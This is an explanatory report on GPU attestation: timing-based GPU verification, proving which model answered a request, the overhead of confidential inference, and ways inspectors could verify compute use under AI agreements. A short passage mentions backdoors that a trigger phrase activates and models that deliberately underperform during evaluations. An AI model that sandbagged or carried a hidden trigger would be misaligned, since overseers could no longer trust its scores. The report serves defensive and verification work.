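The enclave needs the GPU's exact model, number of cores, memory layout and clock speed. If the host has several different GPUs, the enclave must check the fastest first, or the attacker could use that GPU to produce answers for a slower one.

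### How precise the timing was

Ivanov and colleagues tested four versions. The last column is the time the Intel processor needed to repeat the calculation.

| Version | Time on the GPU | Share of the GPU's peak speed | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.494 seconds | 99% | 102 seconds |
| Fixed code with one extra instruction | 0.498 seconds | 98% | 102 seconds |
| Self-modifying code | 0.131 seconds | 75% | 47 seconds |
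| Self-modifying code with an added inner loop | 12.4 seconds | 100% | 2,337 seconds |

Over 100 runs, the time for the unmodified fixed code had a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. The limit was 2.5 standard deviations above the average, at 496.4 milliseconds. With one extra instruction, the minimum time was 496.6 milliseconds, so the tampering was detectable, but by only 0.2 milliseconds. A GPU running the unmodified code would exceed the limit about 0.5% of the time, and the enclave would then repeat the check. If the delays are independent, the GPU would fail twice in a row about once in 40,000 attempts.

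This precise result comes from the version without self-modifying code, which lacks the protection against a second copy. The self-modifying version left a quarter of the GPU's capacity unused because the GPU had to wait for changed instructions to arrive. An attacker might use that spare capacity without causing a delay. The inner loop used the spare capacity but made verification take about 39 minutes, which Ivanov and colleagues consider impractical. They think NVIDIA could remove the conflict by adding an instruction that clears the cache.

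The paper's calculation of how often the checksum would miss part of the code is also unconvincing. The paper calls the probability negligible but gives it as 0.082, or about one in twelve, and the printed formula gives 0.15. The real probability is probably much lower, because the formula seems to ignore that many threads read the code at once.

A relay to a faster GPU is harder to rule out. Suppose a newer GPU in the next room needs 20% less time than the A100. It would save about 99 milliseconds on the half-second check, far more than the millisecond or less that the network might add. Ivanov and colleagues propose shortening the check until the network delay exceeds the time saved. In this example, the check could last no more than about 5 milliseconds, or 1,000 rounds instead of 100,000. Ivanov and colleagues do not show that such a short check could still detect one extra instruction.

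### SAGE still trusts the driver

In their introduction, Ivanov and colleagues promise security even when malicious code is running on the host's processor, but they list the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime as trusted components. They suggest moving an open-source driver into the enclave, much as HIX does, and leave this for future work.

The timed check might catch a driver that altered the verification function, but it would not stop a driver from remapping the GPU's memory after the check passes.

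SAGE also still relies on an embedded secret, which is in the host's processor instead of the GPU. Because the hospital is remote, the enclave has to prove its identity with Intel's attestation keys, which WireTap and TEE.fail extracted. SAGE could serve as an additional check on older GPUs that have no attestation key, provided the hospital already trusts the host's processor and driver. It adds little overhead once the job starts. Multiplying two 6,400 × 6,400 matrices took 215 million clock cycles with or without SAGE, after a check that took 757 million cycles.

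### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, describe a timing method meant to show whether a rented GPU is still the same device, whether it is the model the customer is paying for, and roughly where it is. The method needs neither a manufacturer's key nor an enclave, and a customer can run it as an ordinary CUDA program.

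The multiprocessors on a chip are at different distances from each part of its memory system, so some reads take slightly longer than others. The program measures these delays for each multiprocessor in turn and produces a map. It stores a summary of the map in a small file, the topology certificate, with hashes of the program, the settings and the network measurements. A verifier can check the file without a GPU.

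The map was very stable, with a median variation of 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer card. To test identification, Alpay and Alpay compared this card with an RTX PRO 6000. They assigned each of the 358 multiprocessors to the card whose remaining delay patterns most resembled its own, and every assignment was correct.

But the two cards are different models, with 170 and 188 multiprocessors, so a customer could tell them apart by counting multiprocessors. A provider who secretly moves a job would more likely use another card of the same model. Alpay and Alpay did not test that case and cite earlier research on it. The 358 patterns also come from only two chips, so the perfect score does not give an error rate for identifying GPUs in general.

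The test for identifying the GPU model looks for divisions in the chip's memory system. It found none on a V100. On an H200, it found two groups of 66 multiprocessors, with a delay of 31 cycles for reads between groups. On a B200, which has two pieces of silicon in one package, it found two groups of 74, with a delay of 30 cycles. These patterns could expose a provider who bills for a B200 but supplies a V100. Only one card of each model was tested, so the results do not show how often the test would fail.

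### Testing a claimed location

The location test relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so a round trip of ρ seconds limits the distance from a known landmark to

r = ½ × ρ × ⅔c

where c is the speed of light in a vacuum. A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, for example, puts the machine within 79 kilometres. The verifier draws a circle of this size around each landmark and rejects any claimed location outside one of the circles. Alpay and Alpay also tried false locations, or decoys, to see whether the test would reject them:

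| Machine | Landmarks that answered | Smallest circle | Decoys rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, claimed site in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 of 10 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 169, one of them discarded | 79 km | 11 of 11 |

The paper counts 11 decoys in the first test, but its list contains ten decoys and the true site. The test wrongly accepted Reykjavik, which Alpay and Alpay had to exclude using records of who owned the network. The result for the B200 was within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre. They discarded one landmark because its reported time was impossibly short, probably due to a wrong registered position.

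A host can delay its answers but cannot make them arrive sooner than the signal's travel time allows. A short round trip is therefore evidence that the machine is near the landmark, but a long one does not show that it is far away. If the provider refuses to answer, the test gives no location.

The location result also applies to the computer that answers on the network, which could pass the GPU program to a card somewhere else. Alpay and Alpay argue that the timing map would reveal this, because a different GPU would produce a different map. But the map reaches the customer as a list of numbers through the host's driver, and no key in the GPU signs it. A dishonest provider could record the correct map once and return it later with small random changes, and the hashes in the certificate would match the false data. Alpay and Alpay limit the guarantee to cooperative hosts and regard the manufacturer's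 attestation as stronger where a GPU supports it.

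## Proving which model answered a request

Suppose the hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records, and a provider runs the model on GPUs in somebody else's data centre. The hospital has tested one model and wants to know that this model wrote each summary. The provider could save money by substituting a cheaper one. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, notes that a provider might also make less obvious changes, such as using a quantised copy, in which the weights are rounded to fewer bits, or reducing the amount of text the model can consider when traffic is heavy. The hospital might not notice either change from the summaries.

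### The GPU's report does not identify the model

NVIDIA's verifier returns 31 fields for each GPU in version 3.0 of its format. They cover certificates, firmware versions, the nonce, secure boot, debugging and the GPU's identity, but none contains a hash of a model or of any program running on the GPU. A user asked for this on NVIDIA's forum in *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran*.

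Evidence about the model therefore has to come from software inside the confidential VM, which the host's processor can measure. The hospital needs four claims to hold:

| Claim | Who signs it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode | The GPU, with a key that NVIDIA certifies | A stolen key, or a report relayed from another GPU |
| This software image is running | The host's processor, with a key that Intel or AMD certifies | A stolen processor key, as in TEE.fail |
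| This image loaded these weights | No hardware directly; the measured software checks or reports their hash | A flaw in that software, or a change to the weights after loading |
| This answer came from that session | The VM, with a key that the processor's report covers | A leaked key, or software that passes questions to another model |

The hospital can rely on the software's statement about the weights only if it knows what the software does. Somebody has to read the source code and confirm that building it produces the image the processor measured.

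### Tying the weights to the software

The processor's start-up measurement normally doesn't cover the weights, because the VM reads them from a disk after it starts. Tinfoil addresses this with dm-verity, the Linux feature that can also protect the GPU driver's file. Its tool Modelwrap puts a model's files on a read-only disk image and calculates the top hash of the image's hash tree. Tinfoil includes this hash in the settings that the processor measures at start-up, so the processor's report commits the VM to particular weights before the VM reads any of them.

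A 140-gigabyte model fills about 34 million blocks of 4 kilobytes. Each block has a 32-byte hash, and 128 of these hashes fit into another block, which gets its own hash in turn. Four levels are enough to reach a single top hash. The tree adds

1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + … = 1/127

of the model's size, or 0.79%. This agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. On a fast drive, the checks made loading take about 80% longer. They added nothing afterwards, because the weights were already in the GPU's memory.

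*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a different method. The measured image contains the expected hashes, and a loader checks the downloaded files against them before vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, may load the model. The hashes also cover the model's configuration and its tokenizer, which divides text into the units the model reads. This is useful because changing either can change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

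A server can also hash whatever weights it receives and report the hash. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), a measured open-source server does this for a model with secret weights. Such a server will load any model, so the hospital must compare the reported hash with the one it expects. With Modelwrap or fixed hashes in the image, the wrong model does not load.

For a public model, anyone can download the weights and calculate the expected hash, and the publisher can also sign it. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that since March 2025 the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, with one signature covering a list of hashes for all the model's files. For a secret model, the hospital can confirm that today's model is the one it tested last week, but the hash does not reveal how the model was made.

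### One request, from the key server to the answer

Suppose the model belongs to an AI company that does not want the data centre to copy it. The company encrypts the weights and puts the key on a key server, which releases it only to machines that pass attestation. The sequence below combines the key release in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* with Tinfoil's methods for checking the weights and protecting the connection:

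1. The confidential VM starts. The processor measures its software, including the GPU driver and the expected hash of the weights.
2. The VM's software checks the GPU's report and stops if the check fails.
3. The VM generates a key pair and keeps the private key in its encrypted memory. It obtains a nonce from the key server, and the processor signs a report with the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key.
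4. The key server compares the report with the AI company's rules. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the VM's public key and sends it.
5. The VM decrypts the weights, checks their hashes and loads them onto the GPU.
6. The hospital sends its own nonce and receives a new report from the processor. It checks the measurement and confirms that the public key in the report is the one that secures its connection.
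7. The hospital sends the records through this connection, and the summary comes back the same way.

The AI company and the hospital each check the environment for a different reason. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* explains that the model's owner checks the environment before releasing its key, while the user checks that it runs the approved model and software. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* includes reference values for both the processor and the GPU in the key server's rules.

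Key release protects the weights but does not prove to the hospital which model is running. The AI company could encrypt a different model with the same key, and steps 3 and 4 would still succeed. The hospital needs the hash in the measured software to detect this.

The connection in step 7 also gives the hospital no proof it could show a court. Both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection have the same session keys, so the hospital could have written the answer itself. The VM can solve this by signing a record of each answer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes such a record, which covers the model, the inputs, the output and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The record contains hashes of the private inputs instead of the inputs themselves. The system hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses that hash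 for every answer, so the record would not reveal a later change to the weights in the GPU's memory.

### Hashing a large model on the GPU

Checking the weights more often would help, but hashing 100 gigabytes on a CPU can take several minutes, according to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, Intel Labs, 2025). The paper proposes hashing the model on the GPU that will run it. A standard hash function has to process a file in order, which would leave most of the GPU idle, so the proposed method divides the model into chunks, hashes many at once, and combines the results in a tree. If the model is larger than the GPU's memory, the GPU loads and hashes one chunk at a time.

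Spoczynski and Melara write that this reduces the time for 100 gigabytes from minutes to seconds, but they publish no table of measurements. The claim is plausible because a PCIe connection at the 32 gigabytes per second they cite could deliver the model in about three seconds. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but delivering one gigabyte at that speed takes 31 milliseconds, so this figure could only apply to weights already on the GPU.

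Their comparison may overstate the advantage. Elsewhere they estimate that an ordinary processor would need 50 to 100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each. That is 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes, not several minutes. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report a speed-up of up to 269 times for *Sentry*, an earlier system unrelated to NVIDIA's monitoring product, but only in the time-critical phases of checking a model.

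The security of Spoczynski and Melara's design depends on a trustworthy processor and GPU, and on a future protected connection between them through TDX Connect. They list hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as unavailable on existing hardware. Without these features, a malicious driver could skip the calculation and return the expected hash.

Their printed PyTorch example also has a security gap because it reads the model file once to hash it and again to load it. An attacker who controls the disk could supply the genuine file for the first read and a different one for the second. Modelwrap avoids this by checking each block whenever the VM reads it.

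### Tying a test result to a model

A hash identifies a model but gives no information about its quality. An auditor could test the model, but might not want to give the provider the test questions, because the provider could train the model on them. The provider might not want to give the auditor its weights. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test in an enclave that neither side controls:

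1. The enclave generates a key pair, and the hardware signs a report covering its software and public key.
2. The provider and the auditor check the report. The provider then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor encrypts its questions and test program.
3. The enclave decrypts and hashes everything, runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. It publishes a signed statement in a public log, linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
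5. When a user later wants to use the model, another enclave loads it only if its hash matches the statement. For each answer, the hardware signs the model's hash, the question, the answer and the score together.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's technology for isolating part of a server. It ran on ordinary processors without a GPU, so they used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, quantised to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests of general knowledge, summarisation and toxic conversation. The table also includes the same quantised model without an enclave and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

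| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, which matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the version without one, mainly because it needed a larger rented machine to have four cores of its own.

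The protocol also lets a provider test a quantised copy and then offer the full model, with a signed statement that one came from the other. This proves where the copy came from, but the two may behave differently. In the prototype, the quantised model scored 7.5 percentage points lower on the knowledge test than the 16-bit version, partly because of the lower precision. The hospital should therefore ask for a score for the exact model it will use. *Attestable Audit*, the 2026 proposal with the similar name, would make this easier by running the test on a confidential GPU with the weights as the provider supplies them.

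### A service that publishes its software

Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* describes a working service that follows most of this chain. Tinfoil publishes the source code of its VM image, start-up firmware and other security-critical parts. For each model, a public configuration file lists the hash of the weights and the programs that will run. An automated process on GitHub calculates the measurements that a correct machine should report, signs them, and records them in a public append-only log.

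When a VM with a model starts, it checks the configuration file against a hash in its measured settings and uses dm-verity to check the weights. It also checks each GPU with NVIDIA's attestation tool and does not start if any GPU fails this check. Users' requests go first to a router in its own confidential VM. The user's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the VM that holds the model.

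A user can check several things independently:

- whether the published source code produces the same VM image, byte for byte
- whether the hash of a public model's weights matches the configuration file
- whether the router's measurement matches a release in the public log
- whether the key that secures the connection is the one in the router's attestation report
- which release and measurement the router has accepted for each model.

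The user relies on the router to check the VM that holds the model, because those VMs restrict incoming connections. The user also relies on the VM's start-up software to check the GPU. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, users likewise delegate the GPU check to the attested service. Delegating the check is reasonable if the software is correct, but a user who sees only the processor's report cannot tell whether the software accepted a report relayed from another GPU.

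The router's rules tie each model's name to a code repository, but the router accepts the latest release from it. Tinfoil could therefore publish a release with different weights under the same name, and the router would use it. The public log would contain the change, but a user would have to look for it. A hospital that wants to keep the model it tested should compare the release and measurement with the ones it approved.

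Tinfoil says its billing software is closed-source and receives the user's account key, the model's name, the time and the number of tokens, but no questions or answers. The company says users can check this in the router's source code, which determines what leaves the router. Few hospitals could review that code without outside help.

### What confidential inference costs

Recent measurements suggest that confidential mode need not slow a model much. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that it reduced throughput on an H100 by 4% to 8%, and by less as inputs and batches grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200. Short requests slow down the most because the GPU does less computation for each transfer that the system has to encrypt.

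The most detailed figures come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, in which Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the same models on the same machine with protection on and off.

| Job on B200 GPUs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard version of the SGLang serving software | 34% to 39% |
| One GPU, SGLang with corrections for confidential mode | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
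| Four GPUs, a model with 229 billion weights | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, the same model | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, the same model with short answers | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

The large loss on one GPU comes mainly from sending it commands, not from the model's calculations. Sending a command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.5 otherwise. In a test that imitated a language model, each step needed about 181 commands. Confidential mode lengthened a step from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds when the host sent the commands one at a time, but only from 2,500 to 2,589 when the host bundled them into one.

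Asad and Grunseid estimate the extra time by multiplying the number of commands by 12 microseconds. This gives 2,172 microseconds for 181 commands, but the measured increase was 3,714 microseconds, so the estimate is better treated as a minimum. Standard SGLang lost further time because confidential mode made it wait for each new token to return from the GPU before continuing. The corrected version waits in the background.

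Loading a model also becomes slower. In one test, copying data to the GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second, so a 140-gigabyte model would take 40 seconds to copy instead of about three. The study did not measure how long attestation or starting a confidential VM takes, so it does not give the full delay before a new server can answer its first request. Confidential.ai may have a commercial interest in reporting low overhead, although the paper includes the unfavourable results.

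Schnabl and colleagues predicted that a version of their audit on confidential GPUs might cost five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. The later measurements suggest that the GPU's protection would account for only a small part of the extra cost.

### A verified model can still be wrong

Suppose the model leaves a penicillin allergy out of a patient's summary. The GPU is genuine, the software matches its source code, the weights have the right hash, and the summary came through the right connection. The hospital can prove which model made the mistake, but none of the checks would have prevented it.

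The weights may also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. If the backdoor was there when the publisher calculated the hash, the weights will still pass the hash check. The software around the model can also have flaws, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the risks that its confidential architecture does not cover.

A certified test score gives some information about a model's quality, but only on the questions in the test. The *Attestable Audits* prototype could produce authentic evidence that its model answered almost half of the knowledge questions wrongly. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research on models that deliberately underperform during evaluations. An enclave would accurately record such a model's misleading score.

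## Proving to an inspector what a data centre ran

Unlike the hospital, which wanted a machine to do its work properly, an inspector wants an account of work that the machine's owner may prefer to hide. Suppose an agreement requires companies to declare every AI training run of more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and an inspector has to find out whether one company has complied. The company controls the driver, the host and the building, and it may have other buildings the inspector doesn't know about.

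Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, treats such an owner as a "covert adversary", which breaks the rule only if it can still appear to comply. Shavit counts a refusal to answer the inspector as a sign of guilt, as a financial auditor would, so the owner has to produce answers that look right.

### What a chip can report about itself

| The inspector's question | Does present attestation report it? | Could new firmware report it? |
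|---|---|---|
| Which chips exist? | Only the identity of chips that answer | No, because nobody questions a chip that the owner has hidden |
| Where is each chip? | No | Partly, by signing the answer to a timed request |
| How much computing has it done? | No | Yes, with a protected counter or log, but only for that chip |
| Was the work training or inference? | No | Partly, by logging the model weights in its memory |

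The driver already reports utilisation figures, but it can falsify them. A trustworthy counter of operations would have to be in the chip's firmware, keep its value through a loss of power, and have that value included in the signed report. Even then, it would not show what the operations were for.

Purpose is the hardest of the four. Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing unrelated work such as climate modelling. Training keeps changing a model's weights, whereas inference doesn't, so two copies of the memory taken an hour apart should show different weights during training and the same weights during inference. Training a large model also needs far more traffic between chips. Neither clue is conclusive. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a model spends much of its training time generating answers, which looks a lot like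 inference.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting compares the work that a company's chips could have done with the work that the company has declared. Suppose it declares 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the peak speed of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the chips average 40% of that speed for 30 days, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25

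operations, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. One month is therefore enough to cross the threshold.

At full speed the same chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations. Real jobs never reach full speed, because chips wait for data and for each other, so the inspector has to judge how much of the difference is ordinary inefficiency. If the company reports 40% of full speed for a job that should have reached 55%, the missing 15 percentage points are 3.9 × 10^24 operations a month, and three months of that would hide a run above the threshold.

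*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the total against physical measurements such as power use. This requires estimating how fast a given job should run and how much power it should draw, which the paper lists as an unsolved research problem.

### The chips that nobody declared

Now suppose the company has another 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. They would also perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations if they ran for 300 days at the same speed and utilisation. All 10,000 declared chips could return authentic reports every day, with correct firmware and accurate counters, and the inspector would still learn nothing about the warehouse. The hidden chips may have valid keys, but no verifier sends them a nonce.

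Baker and colleagues therefore say the inspector has to confirm both that the declared computing was what the company says it was and that there was no undeclared computing, in known or hidden data centres. Attestation mainly helps with declared computing. Their study is limited to the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the warehouse in this example is at the lower edge of what they hope to detect.

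To make chips harder to hide, Shavit proposes counting them at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind needed for efficient AI training. An international group of governments would monitor production at these plants and follow each batch through cutting and packaging. If any went missing, the last holder would be responsible. A directory would then list each finished chip's identifier and owner, and owners would have to report resales and losses.

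Such a directory would give the inspector the total that attestation cannot supply. It would work best for future chips. When Shavit wrote, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them all. The smallest run an inspector can reliably detect depends on how much computing those older chips can still do.

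### Shavit's logged snapshots

Shavit proposes recording what each chip in the directory has been training. The scheme relies on the fact that each chip in a training run holds and continually updates part of the weights, because a large model does not fit on one chip.

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its part of the weights to the host's storage. In Shavit's examples this happens once every ten days on average.
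2. The firmware hashes the copy and saves the hash in memory on the chip that only the firmware can write. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the inspector trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before it resumes work.
3. The company keeps a transcript of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints of the whole model. It gives the inspector hashes of these transcripts.
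4. The inspector selects chips at random. He visits them or has them sent to a neutral site, confirms their serial numbers, reads the saved hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
5. For each hash, the company must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that created them.
6. The two sides check the transcript on a small cluster of computers that both trust and that has no network connection.
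7. If the transcript is genuine, the inspector can test it against the rule, for example by adding up the operations.

The driver has little opportunity to interfere. It cannot predict when the next snapshot will happen, so it cannot swap in harmless weights beforehand. It can damage the copy on the host's disk, but then the company has no weights that match the hash, which the inspector treats as a failure.

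The firmware needs the location of the weights in memory, but the company's software decides where they go. One remedy is to log the program along with the weights, so that the inspector can work out the layout later. A more intrusive remedy is to let the chip run only programs that a trusted server has checked and signed.

Data centres also run work other than training, such as climate models. Until researchers can distinguish such work from a training run, some chips will have to be exempt from logging, and the scheme proves only that no forbidden training took place on the other chips.

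The H100 already has many of the hardware features that Shavit assumes, including signed firmware, protection against loading old firmware versions, and a private key. The logging firmware is still a proposal, though it has a partial precedent in the firmware NVIDIA once used to limit cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspector cannot examine every chip, but he does not need to. Suppose the company has altered 1% of its chips so that they log false hashes, and the inspector examines 300 at random. The probability that he misses every altered chip is

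0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The result depends strongly on how many chips the company has altered. The table assumes a very large stock of chips.

| Share of chips altered | Chance that 300 checks miss them all | Checks needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Practically zero | 29 |
| 1% | 4.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 |

This favours the inspector when the rule concerns only large runs, because a large run needs many chips. Shavit gives a formula for the number of chips, s, that the inspector must examine in each period. In the simple case where the run lasts exactly one period, it is

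s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), with q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT))

Here p is the desired probability of catching the run, H is the number of operations in it, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the period in days, C is the number of chips the company owns, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. The first part of q is the share of the company's chips that the run needs. The second is the probability that a chip in the run saved at least one snapshot. Together they give the chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence.

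Suppose a company has 100,000 chips of the kind described above, each saving one snapshot every ten days, and uses some of them for a 30-day run of 10^25 operations. The run needs 3.9% of the chips, and 95% of those will have saved a snapshot during it, so q is about 3.7%. The inspector has to examine 62 chips a month to catch the run with 90% probability.

Using fewer chips for longer would hardly help the company avoid detection, as long as those chips are in the directory. If it runs a tenth as many chips for ten times as long, the inspector has ten times as many opportunities to select each one. Shavit calculates that the company's chance of avoiding detection would rise by less than 5%.

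The formula's stated probability applies only to runs that continue to at least twice the threshold. A snapshot from the first 10^25 operations doesn't prove a violation, because the company could have stopped there. An inspector who wants to catch smaller violations has to set a lower threshold.

Shavit also estimates that if the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of this size. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 nuclear inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the number of chips.

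All these calculations assume that the company cannot predict which chips the inspector will choose, and that the inspector can recognise an altered chip. Shavit expects tampering to leave marks, because most attacks on hardware damage the chip. But the TEE.fail attack took keys from host processors through their removable memory modules, a method that need not leave any damage. This matters because Shavit suggests that a chip without its own attestation hardware could rely on a host processor permanently attached to it.

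### Checking a training transcript

Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original, so the two sides repeat only some short segments. They start from one checkpoint, train on the recorded data for a certain number of steps, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. They allow a margin when comparing because small hardware differences accumulate and prevent an exact match.

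Repeating even 1% of a run of 10^25 operations would take a trusted cluster of 100 chips at 40% utilisation 29 days.

Shavit took the method from earlier work called Proof-of-Learning, in which the person who trained a model uses a transcript to prove ownership. Other researchers have since published ways to get a false transcript past the original checks. The inspector's version is harder to secure because the company, unlike a model thief, knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a convincing fake than it spent on the forbidden run.

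The company could falsely claim that a logged snapshot contains only random starting weights, or could present one long run as several short ones, each supposedly starting from random weights. The rules can prevent both tricks simply by requiring every run to start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed, so that the inspector can recalculate them.

The company could also be required to log a hash of its settings and training data before the run begins. At that point it does not know which weights the firmware will record, so it cannot tailor a false transcript to match them. This does not work for forms of reinforcement learning in which the model creates its own training data during the run. No method of checking transcripts has yet been proven both efficient and hard to fool, and Shavit leaves that problem open.

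### A second processor beside the chip

Other researchers would rather not depend on the accelerator's own firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip and all its memory into a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and everything outside the enclosure, and can read all instructions and data passing in either direction. It can also sign what leaves and encrypt it so that only the intended recipient can read it.

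The driver stays outside the enclosure. It still sends the chip its work, but it can't change the record of that work or remove an instruction from it. To tamper with the record, the owner would have to break open the enclosure without destroying or triggering anything inside.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets out what the second processor needs. It must be fast enough to handle the traffic and able to resist physical attacks that get through the enclosure. It also needs a secure source of random numbers and a reliable clock, without which the owner could interfere with any rule about computing per month. The proposal suggests certifying it much like the hardware modules that banks and others use to protect keys.

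Even with a complete record of instructions, the guarantee processor would need software that could recognise a training program that a company had disguised as something else. Baker and colleagues list this as an open problem for records made on the chip as well, because an inspector with access to the chip's programs and memory still needs a way to identify work that the owner has tried to obscure.

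### Combining several kinds of evidence

An inspector cannot answer every question with a single mechanism, so Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers". Each could verify compliance on its own if fully developed. One uses security features in the chips, one uses external taps that record traffic between chips, and one uses external sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

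They based the study on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and published it as a working paper before formal peer review. They found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expect owners to be able to evade the chip-based and device-based layers until there is substantial further research.

| Part | What exists | New hardware needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot and signed identity reports | In use on GPUs such as the H100 | Only to replace older chips |
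| Logged weight snapshots | A design | Possibly not, if the chip already has a suitable root of trust |
| Transcript checks | Research methods that attackers have fooled | A small cluster that both sides trust |
| Directory of chip owners | Some tracking for export controls | No |
| Guarantee processor and enclosure | Designs | Yes |
| Network taps and power sensors | Designs, and perhaps some suitable existing devices | Yes, but owners could add some versions to existing machines |
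| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Established practice in other fields | No |

Methods that rely on people are the most ready for use. They can also uncover a hidden warehouse of 1,000 chips, because somebody has to install and maintain them. Whether anyone talks depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, though money may encourage them. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, senators have passed a bill that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports.

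Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet feasible, but that inspections of data centres can often do the same job. This is probably right for counting chips and reading power meters, but an inspector cannot tell what GPUs are computing by looking at them.

### NVIDIA's software for locating GPUs

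Governments have made the most progress on locating chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and wants to know whether exported chips have stayed where it allowed them to go. NVIDIA's main tool for checking this is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data-centre GPUs.

The customer installs an open-source program, called an agent, on its own servers. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only. The agent sends NVIDIA's service the GPU's signed report, which the service checks daily or on request. It also sends telemetry such as utilisation, temperature and errors, which it collects through the host's software. The GPU's signature protects only the report, so an altered driver could still falsify the telemetry.

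The service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the newest generation. It can monitor Hopper GPUs such as the H100 but does not attest them, even though the H100 can sign reports.

Response times give an estimate of a chip's location. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), citing an earlier Reuters report, explains that the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers shows which country a chip is in. Under the speed-of-light limit that Alpay and Alpay's location test also uses, a device that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China.

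That test could locate only the computer that answered, not the GPU. If Fleet Intelligence has the same weakness, a smuggler could leave a computer in Singapore and use it to forward signed reports from GPUs in China. NVIDIA's introduction to Fleet Intelligence does not explain how the service ties the timing to the GPU.

To prevent this, the GPU would have to sign a nonce within the time limit. Every millisecond the verifier allows for signing adds 100 kilometres to the radius, unless the verifier can subtract a known minimum signing time.

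Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, and Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. It said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

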